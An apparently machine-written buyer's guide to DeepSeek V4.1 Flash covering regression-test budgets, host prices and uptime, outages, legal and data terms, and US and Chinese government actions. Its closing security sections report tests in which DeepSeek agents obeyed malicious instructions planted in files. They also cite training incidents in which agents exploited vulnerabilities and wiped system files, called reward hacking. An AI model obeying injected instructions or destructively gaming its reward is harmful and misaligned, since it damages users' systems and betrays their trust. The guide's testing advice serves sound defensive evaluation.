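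The October weights are a separate download, so both versions remain available to anyone who runs the model. The name "DeepSeek V4.1 Flash" can refer to either version, so a company that uses another host should ask which one the host serves and whether the host will replace it without notice.

Until the end of October, web searches that agents made through DeepSeek's servers in Claude Code, Codex and DeepSeek Harness were free. DeepSeek now charges $0.75 per 1,000 calls. Ten searches in a run add three quarters of a cent, or about 11% of the billing agent's off-peak cost.

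### What each model change costs a customer

A company that relies on deepseek-flash needs regression tests, which check that the model still correctly does tasks it used to get right. The tasks from the original trial are a good source. The company could select 40 that the model passed on all three attempts and write an automatic check for each, such as a test that the repaired billing code must pass.

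Forty tasks are enough to detect a large decline. If the model normally has a 97% chance of passing each task, it will fail five or more in less than 1% of test runs, so five failures are a reasonable threshold for investigating. A new version with only an 85% chance on each task will reach that threshold about three times in four. The test would usually miss a fall of two or three percentage points, which would take several hundred tasks to detect.

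The tests should also record the number of output tokens. DeepSeek said that the October version writes shorter answers, so a sudden drop in length could be a sign of a new model even when the success rate stays the same. Running the tests every night would help catch changes that DeepSeek does not announce. 快科技 reported, on thin evidence, that DeepSeek might be testing V4.1 Pro under V4 Pro's name, which suggests that such changes can happen.

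The following budget is invented but uses the same $60 hourly rate as the earlier examples. It assumes five to nine model changes a year. Five matches the history of deepseek-chat, and nine matches the pace from July to October.

| Cost in the first year | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Writing automatic checks | 40 tasks × 1 hour × $60 | $2,400 |
| Nightly tests | 365 × 40 runs × $0.066 | $964 |
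| Investigating failures and adjusting prompts | 5–9 changes × 8 hours × $60 | $2,400–4,320 |
| Checking 50 results by hand after each change | 5–9 changes × 50 × $5 | $1,250–2,250 |
| Total | | $7,014–9,934 |

Staff time is about nine tenths of the total. The earlier example's saving of $3.61 per accepted task over GPT-5.6 Sol would cover these costs after roughly 1,900 to 2,800 tasks. A small team may not have that many. It could test weekly and write fewer checks, but it would still need someone available when a new version breaks something.

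Some organisations, like the education department with the student chatbot, also have to repeat a safety review. Forty coding tasks would not detect a change in how well a model follows instructions on sensitive topics, so these organisations need prompts that test the model's behaviour as well as its accuracy.

A company that keeps fixed weights will probably want a better model eventually, so it would still have these costs, but it can choose when to upgrade. Upgrading twice a year instead of five to nine times would save about $2,200 to $5,100 in the budget above, and the company could schedule the work so that it doesn't interrupt another project.

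### Prices at five other hosts

Buyers can choose from many hosts besides DeepSeek. ModelIndex.ai's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026) compared 31 providers on 8 October, nine days before the new weights came out. The table shows five of them alongside DeepSeek, with prices per million tokens. The last column gives the cost, at those prices, of one run of the billing agent, which uses 4 million cached tokens, 120,000 new ones and 60,000 output tokens.

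| Host | New input | Cached input | Output | Tokens per second | Uptime | Example run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInfra | $0.14 | $0.004 | $0.42 | 145 | 100% | $0.06 |
| DeepSeek, off-peak | $0.15 | $0.003 | $0.60 | – | 100% | $0.07 |
| Relace | $0.018 | $0.01 | $1.00 | 23 | 100% | $0.10 |
| Fireworks | $0.30 | $0.006 | $1.20 | 48 | 82.9% | $0.13 |
| Alibaba | $0.30 | $0.03 | $1.20 | 116 | 100% | $0.23 |
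| Wafer | $0.045 | $0.044 | $1.20 | 94 | 100% | $0.25 |

Wafer charges less than a third of DeepSeek's off-peak price for new input, but the run costs almost four times as much on Wafer. Wafer discounts cached input by only about 2%, so the 4 million repeated tokens cost nearly 18 cents, compared with about 1 cent at DeepSeek. Alibaba and Fireworks charge the same prices for new input and output, so the whole 10-cent difference between their totals comes from cached input.

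Relace's very low input price helps with some jobs. To summarise a document of 100,000 new tokens in 2,000 tokens, a company would pay about 0.4 cents at Relace, 1.5 cents at DeepInfra and 1.6 cents at DeepSeek. But no single host offers the headline prices on ModelIndex.ai, $0.018 for input and $0.18 for output "via Relace". The output price comes from another company, Decart, and Relace charges more than five times as much for output.

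DeepInfra's price for cached input in this list is also far below the $0.06 used in the self-hosting comparison, possibly because the two figures come from different dates or types of service. At the October prices, a rented server would have to be busy about 81% of the time, not 13%, to match DeepInfra's cost for long agent sessions. A company should therefore get a current quote before renting GPUs to avoid another host's charges.

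A more expensive host can still be the better choice if it promises not to change the weights. An agent run costs 16 cents more at Alibaba than at DeepSeek off-peak. If Alibaba made that promise, the $2,200 to $5,100 saved on model changes would cover the extra cost of about 13,500 to 31,500 runs a year.

### Speed and uptime

At the speeds in the table, the billing agent's output for one run would take about seven minutes to generate at DeepInfra, 21 at Fireworks and 43 at Relace. If a developer is waiting, the developer's lost time costs far more than the tokens. Relace's slower speed matters much less for documents that the company processes overnight.

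At least five other hosts were faster than any in the table. The fastest were Makora at 218 tokens per second, CoreWeave at 189 and Modal at 170. ModelIndex.ai gave no speed for DeepSeek's own API, but Yotta Labs reports that Artificial Analysis measured the launch version there at 214 tokens per second. Several hosts can therefore come close to DeepSeek's speed, but many do not.

Agents also wait for the first token on every call. Over 40 calls, this delay adds up to 14 seconds at DeepInfra (0.36 seconds per call) and almost two and a half minutes at another host, GMICloud (3.7 seconds per call). GMICloud generates text slightly faster than DeepInfra, but an agent that makes many short calls would still finish sooner at DeepInfra.

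The effect of downtime on an agent depends on how the failures are spread. If 17.1% of calls to Fireworks failed at random, an agent making 40 calls would almost never finish without retries. At 97.1% uptime, the figure for both Morph and GMICloud, random failures would still interrupt about two thirds of such runs. If Fireworks instead had one long outage, most runs would be unaffected. A harness that retries failed calls can deal with most random errors but not with a long outage.

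### Checking whether two hosts give equally good answers

ModelIndex.ai compares prices, speeds and uptimes, but a buyer also needs to know whether each host's answers are equally good. Two hosts can use the same weights and get different results if their effort settings or tool-call parsers differ. A host can also compress the weights further to save memory, which may reduce quality.

The number formats that hosts advertise are a poor guide to the quality of their copies. Most of the weights in DeepSeek's own files are already in four bits, yet Yotta Labs describes those files as an eight-bit version. So although ModelIndex.ai lists an eight-bit format for DeepInfra and a four-bit format for Decart, this doesn't show that Decart's copy is worse. It is more useful to ask a host whether it runs DeepSeek's published files unchanged and, if not, which parts it has altered.

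Small differences in the reliability of tool calls can have a large effect on agents. If a host garbles one call in 100, a 40-call run has a 33% chance of at least one bad call. If it garbles one in 1,000, the chance is 4%. A company can test this by having the agent make 500 tool calls at each host and counting those that the harness can't parse or that don't match the tool's definition. A host with a 1% error rate has less than a 1% chance of getting through 500 calls without an error. At the billing agent's token counts, the test would cost about 83 cents at DeepSeek and $2.85 at Alibaba.

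The company can then run its regression tasks on both hosts, with the same numeric effort setting and output limit. Both hosts must serve the same weights. If one still serves the launch version while DeepSeek has moved to the October version, the comparison will mix differences between hosts with differences between models. If the company can't find out which version a host serves, it should leave that host out of the test.

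### Outages and request limits at DeepSeek

ModelIndex.ai's uptime of 100% for DeepSeek dates from 8 October. Trackers and news reports recorded at least five incidents over the next eight weeks:

| Date in 2026 | Time (UTC) | What failed | Recorded length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 October | – | Major outage | 10 minutes |
| 15 October | Before 06:38 | Part of the web chat and API | – |
| 7 November | 07:11 | Part of the V4.1 Flash and V4 Pro APIs, chat and search | – |
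| 25 November | 01:20 | V4 Pro API | 3 minutes |
| 1 December | 07:16 | "Platform Service" | – |

APIStatus.watch's *DeepSeek outage history* (2026) records the first incident and gives DeepSeek an uptime of 99.92% for October. The figure seems to cover only about nine days of the month, because tracking began on 3 October and ten minutes of downtime is 0.08% of that period. It therefore seems to stop at that outage and leave out the one on 15 October, which TechNode's *DeepSeek implements fix after partial outage affects chat and API services* (2026) covered.

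The 7 November incident is the only one for which a source, outages.live's *DeepSeek Web/API Partially Unavailable* (2026), names the V4.1 Flash API. The 1 December fault, reported in outages.live's *DeepSeek Platform Service is not available* (2026), may have affected only the website where developers manage their accounts.

The four incidents with a known time all happened during the day in Beijing, when it was night in New York and, for three of the four, early morning in Berlin. With so few cases this could easily be chance, but a European company that runs important jobs early in the morning has some reason to arrange a backup.

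Using a second host as a backup adds little to token costs. The backup has no cache of the conversation when it takes over, so it has to process the whole conversation once at the full input price, which comes to 3 cents for 100,000 tokens at Alibaba. Staff time costs more, because the company has to run the same compatibility and regression tests on the backup and repeat them when either host changes its model.

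A company planning a very large job should also ask DeepSeek how many simultaneous requests it allows. Sorting a million emails at three and a half seconds each takes almost ten hours with 100 requests at a time, but about one hour with 1,000.

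## Legal terms, data protection and security tests

Some companies will have to rule out DeepSeek's own service whatever it costs, because of where it stores data, what its contract says or who their customers are. Using another host or self-hosting avoids many of these obstacles but doesn't change how the model behaves, so a company still has to find out whether V4.1 Flash follows malicious instructions or writes unsafe code.

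### What the MIT licence provides

DeepSeek published the weights under the MIT licence, a standard licence for free software. According to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, anyone may use, modify, distribute and sell the model if they keep the copyright and permission notice. A company can therefore train V4.1 Flash further on its own invoices, build it into a product and keep its changes private. DeepSeek could choose a stricter licence for its next model, but copies of V4.1 Flash would keep the MIT licence.

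The user takes on the risk, because the MIT licence comes with no warranty, support or indemnity (a promise to cover the customer's costs if someone else sues). If a software firm claims that a billing repair written by V4.1 Flash copies its code, a self-hosting company pays for its own defence. Under its *Service terms* (2026), OpenAI indemnifies API customers against claims that a model's output infringes intellectual property, with exceptions such as cases where the customer knew or should have known of the problem.

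Hosts can add their own terms, as NVIDIA does for V4 Flash, so a buyer who wants support or an indemnity should look for it in the host's contract.

### DeepSeek's API contract

DeepSeek's API customers get little more protection than people who download the weights. Under its *DSeek Open Platform Terms of Service* (2026), in force since 29 April, DeepSeek provides the service "as is", doesn't guarantee that outputs are accurate or secure, and caps its liability to each customer at the fees that customer used in the past twelve months.

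Low prices make that limit very low. A company that runs the billing agent 1,000 times a month, always off-peak, spends about $792 a year. It could recover no more than that, even if one faulty repair sent wrong invoices to thousands of customers.

The contract's indemnity protects DeepSeek. The customer must cover DeepSeek's costs if a third party makes a claim because the customer violated the terms, the law or someone else's rights. Mainland Chinese law governs disputes, and lawsuits go to the courts where DeepSeek has its registered office. An older English version of the terms (DeepSeek, 2025) has nearly the same rules on warranty, liability and governing law. DeepSeek can change the terms with seven days' notice, so a company should save a copy of the version it accepts.

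Two other clauses could affect which tasks a company chooses. Customers may not send material that needs an export licence, which excludes some engineering and defence work. They may use the model's outputs to train other models, so a company could train its own small model on thousands of emails that V4.1 Flash has sorted.

### Where the data go and whether DeepSeek can train on them

DeepSeek (2026) states in its privacy policy of 10 February that it collects, processes and stores personal data in China. It keeps users' inputs for as long as they have an account, so the disk cache's 72-hour lifetime does not indicate how long DeepSeek retains data. It may share data with other companies in its group, for purposes including model training, and with public authorities when it believes in good faith that this is necessary. It also tells users not to submit sensitive personal data, such as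 information about health or ethnic origin, which alone rules out its service for medical records and much personnel work.

The policy does not cover data from people who use another company's application built on the API. DeepSeek makes that company responsible for informing its users and for having a legal basis to pass on their data.

DeepSeek's API terms don't mention training on API requests, but they supplement its general terms of use. In those terms, dated 27 March, DeepSeek (2026) reserves the right to use inputs and outputs "to a minimal extent" to improve its services, after encrypting the data and removing details that identify individuals. It counts APIs among those services, so this permission seems to cover API requests.

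Customers can opt out by switching off the "Improve the model for everyone" setting. DeepSeek uses one account for its chat service and its API, but neither document specifies whether the setting covers both. A company should turn it off before sending any data and ask DeepSeek to confirm in writing that it applies to the API. Removing names might not protect a trade secret in the company's source code.

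A European company that sends its customers' invoices through DeepSeek's API is exporting the data itself and will normally have to justify the transfer under EU law. This differs from using the chatbot. *DeepSeek and the China data question*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explains that chatbot users' data go straight from Europe to China without any organisation in the EU handling them on the way. DeepSeek promises "appropriate safeguards" where the law requires them and has appointed a representative whom people in the EU and the UK can contact, but the data still go to China.

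A company's promises to its customers can be stricter than the law. Ropes & Gray's *DeepSeek* (2025), a law firm's note on an earlier version of DeepSeek's privacy policy, advised companies to check the policy for conflicts with their own obligations. A contract that forbids sharing a client's files with third parties could rule out DeepSeek's API and every other outside host.

A host in the buyer's own region can run the same weights without sending anything to DeepSeek. The buyer still needs a contract that specifies where the host keeps prompts and backups, how long it keeps them, who can read them and whether it may train on them. A regional host need not cost much more per token than DeepSeek, since some hosts charge about the same for the billing agent. Self-hosting costs more for most companies but keeps prompts on their own systems, unless the agent's tools send them elsewhere, for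 example by pasting part of a contract into a web search.

The legal review would add $6,000 to the cost if a lawyer spent 20 hours on these questions at a hypothetical rate of $300 an hour. That equals the saving over GPT-5.6 Sol on about 1,660 accepted tasks in the earlier example with $5 checks.

### The US order against DeepSeek products

A Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order now bars US federal civilian agencies from buying DeepSeek's products and requires them to remove those they have. DHS published the order on 20 October, though it carries a release date of 24 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". It excludes national security systems, but a December 2025 law already restricts DeepSeek in those used for intelligence.

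Agencies have 60 days to request exceptions, but DHS didn't make clear when that period starts. It ended on 22 September, four weeks before publication, if counted from 24 July, or ends on 19 December if counted from 20 October.

The order does not cover private computers or personal use (Udinmwen, 2026, *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*). But when such an order applies to a US government contract, the contractor may not supply the excluded products or use them to carry out the work. *FASCSA Enforcement Begins*, a guide by the law firm PilieroMazza, explains this rule in connection with an earlier order against the cybersecurity company Acronis.

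A ban on the DeepSeek app, or on using it on official devices, would not by itself stop anyone from running the weights on another server. The US order seems to go further. Some of DHS's concerns, such as the transfer of prompts to China and security flaws in the iPhone app, apply only to DeepSeek's own service. But DHS also warned that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", a risk that would apply wherever the weights run.

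DHS cited no tests of V4.1 Flash, and the order is dated July, almost seven weeks before the model's release. The order binds agencies regardless of the strength of the evidence behind it. A contractor should assume that it covers self-hosted copies and American hosts unless the agency confirms otherwise in writing. The contractor should also ask its software suppliers which models they use, because a coding assistant sold under another name could run on V4.1 Flash. Udinmwen describes such third-party products as hard to track.

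A company with both federal and private customers could still use the model for its private customers, but it would have to keep the two kinds of work separate and be able to prove it. For a small firm, the simplest solution may be to use a different model for all its work.

### The accusation of copying American models

On 8 September, two days before the release of V4.1 Flash, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies alleged that DeepSeek had run organised campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models since late 2024, using fraudulent accounts and intermediaries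 that hid where requests came from. They said the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying the government directed them.

The next day, China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. It said distillation was common practice and that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and it threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese AI companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The Next Web reported that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

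The two sides disagree more about whether these companies had any right to use distillation in this way than about whether it happens. Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026). If the companies used disguised accounts, as the agencies say, that would suggest they knew they were breaking such terms.

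For now, the accusation does not stop a buyer from using V4.1 Flash. It is an advisory, and the DHS order doesn't rely on it. But sanctions could follow, and American hosts might then drop the model at short notice. A company can prepare by testing a second model from a developer that the agencies did not accuse. Z.AI's GLM-5.3 would be a poor backup because the agencies also accused Z.AI. A saved copy of the weights would help if a host withdrew the model, but not if a law prohibited using them.

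### China's draft export controls

China might also restrict what its companies release abroad. On 16 October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or APIs. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases.

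If the draft becomes final in this form, it should therefore not affect DeepSeek's API or the published weights of V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek published the October version one day after the draft appeared. The rules matter more for planning. If V4.1 Pro or a later Flash model needed an export licence, its weights might arrive late or not at all, and companies that self-host would have to stay with an older model or switch developers. A complete stop is less likely because the draft simplifies licensing for open-source exports.

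### Risks that self-hosting removes and risks it keeps

| Risk | DeepSeek's API | Another host | Self-hosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier stores prompts in China | Yes | Depends on the contract | No |
| Supplier trains on prompts | Possible unless the customer opts out | Depends on the contract | No |
| US federal order applies to government work | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| Agent obeys a malicious instruction in a file | Possible | Possible | Possible |
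| Model writes insecure code | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Model gives slanted political answers | Possible | Possible | Possible |

Self-hosting can even leave a company with fewer safeguards against the last three risks, because DeepSeek's optional safety check comes with its API but not with the weights.

### The US government's latest test of a DeepSeek model

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tests foreign and American models. Its latest evaluation of a DeepSeek model, in April, covered V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026). CAISI ran the weights on its own cloud GPUs at maximum effort and used nine benchmarks. It concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models.

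| Test | V4 Pro, April | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (rewriting software in another programming language) | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32% | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46% | – | 63% | 79% |
| Overall rating | 800 | 749 | 999 | 1260 |

On CAISI's scale, 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scores 460 points higher than V4 Pro, so its odds are about 12.5 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

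V4 Pro looked better in DeepSeek's own tests, where it matched models only two months old. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included some that aren't public, such as PortBench, so its estimate is harder to influence. The gap between the two evaluations is one more reason to treat DeepSeek's favourable scores for V4.1 Flash with caution. CAISI agreed with DeepSeek that V4 Pro was good value. It considered GPT-5.4 mini the only American model comparable in both ability and price. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

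The hacking result measures whether the model can break into deliberately vulnerable systems. It is not a security rating, because it does not measure whether an attacker can misuse an agent built on the model. The published evaluation has no results for resistance to malicious instructions or for censorship.

### Security tests of older models

CAISI tested earlier DeepSeek models for those problems in 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported security weaknesses and censorship. In one test, CAISI placed malicious instructions in material that agents read while working, to see whether the agents would abandon the user's task. Agents based on R1-0528, a DeepSeek model from May 2025, were on average 12 times as likely to follow the malicious instructions as agents based on leading American models.

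A ratio alone doesn't show how dangerous an agent is. If the American models obeyed one attack in 1,000, the DeepSeek agents would obey about one in 83, but if the American models obeyed one in 20, the DeepSeek agents would obey more than half. DeepSeek has also changed the architecture and training since then, so a buyer has good reason to run this kind of test on V4.1 Flash but can't predict the outcome from this result.

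To measure political bias, CAISI asks models questions on which the Chinese Communist Party has known positions and calculates the average percentage of the party's talking points that the answers agree with. CAISI (2025) expanded the set of questions in December, so its scores are not comparable with those in the earlier report. A difference between the two reports' scores for the same model is not evidence that the model changed.

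In early December 2026, the online news list of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, included items on V4 Pro and on Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 but no evaluation of V4.1 Flash. There appears to be no published independent test of either version of V4.1 Flash for resistance to malicious instructions, the security of its code or political bias.

The most direct evidence comes from DeepSeek's technical report. According to The Next Web, the report says that agents occasionally exploited newly published vulnerabilities or wiped important system files in their test environments during training. DeepSeek treats these incidents as reward hacking. The finished model may do this less often, but the incidents show that an agent can cause damage even when nobody is attacking it. The billing agent should therefore work on a disposable copy of the code, without passwords to live systems, and a person should approve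 any action that deletes data.

### Security tests a company can run itself

Gartner advises starting with non-critical work, partly to check a model's "governance fit". This advice also suits V4.1 Flash, because it gives the company time to run three tests before the agent handles anything important.

To test resistance to malicious instructions, the company can hide a harmless instruction in the files the agent reads, such as a request to write a particular word in a log, and count how often the agent obeys. If it never obeys in *n* runs, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is roughly 3 ÷ *n*, or 3% for 100 runs and 1% for 300. At the billing agent's off-peak price, 300 runs cost about $20. The limit applies only to the kinds of instruction tested, and a determined attacker would try others, so a good result doesn't justify giving the agent more access than it needs.

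The repairs from the 100-task trial can also be used to test code security. A reviewer using an automatic scanner can examine the anonymised repairs from V4.1 Flash and the company's present model. Reviewing all 200 repairs at ten minutes each would take about 33 hours and cost $2,000 at $60 an hour. Counting only flaws that a repair introduced keeps old faults in the billing software from distorting the comparison.

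Political bias hardly matters in an agent that corrects invoices, but it could matter to a publisher, a school or a company whose chatbot answers questions from the public. These organizations can test for it by writing 50 questions on sensitive subjects their users raise, asking each one in every language they support, and having people who know the subject grade the answers. The questions should cover both China and domestic topics, and they should repeat the test whenever the model's weights change.
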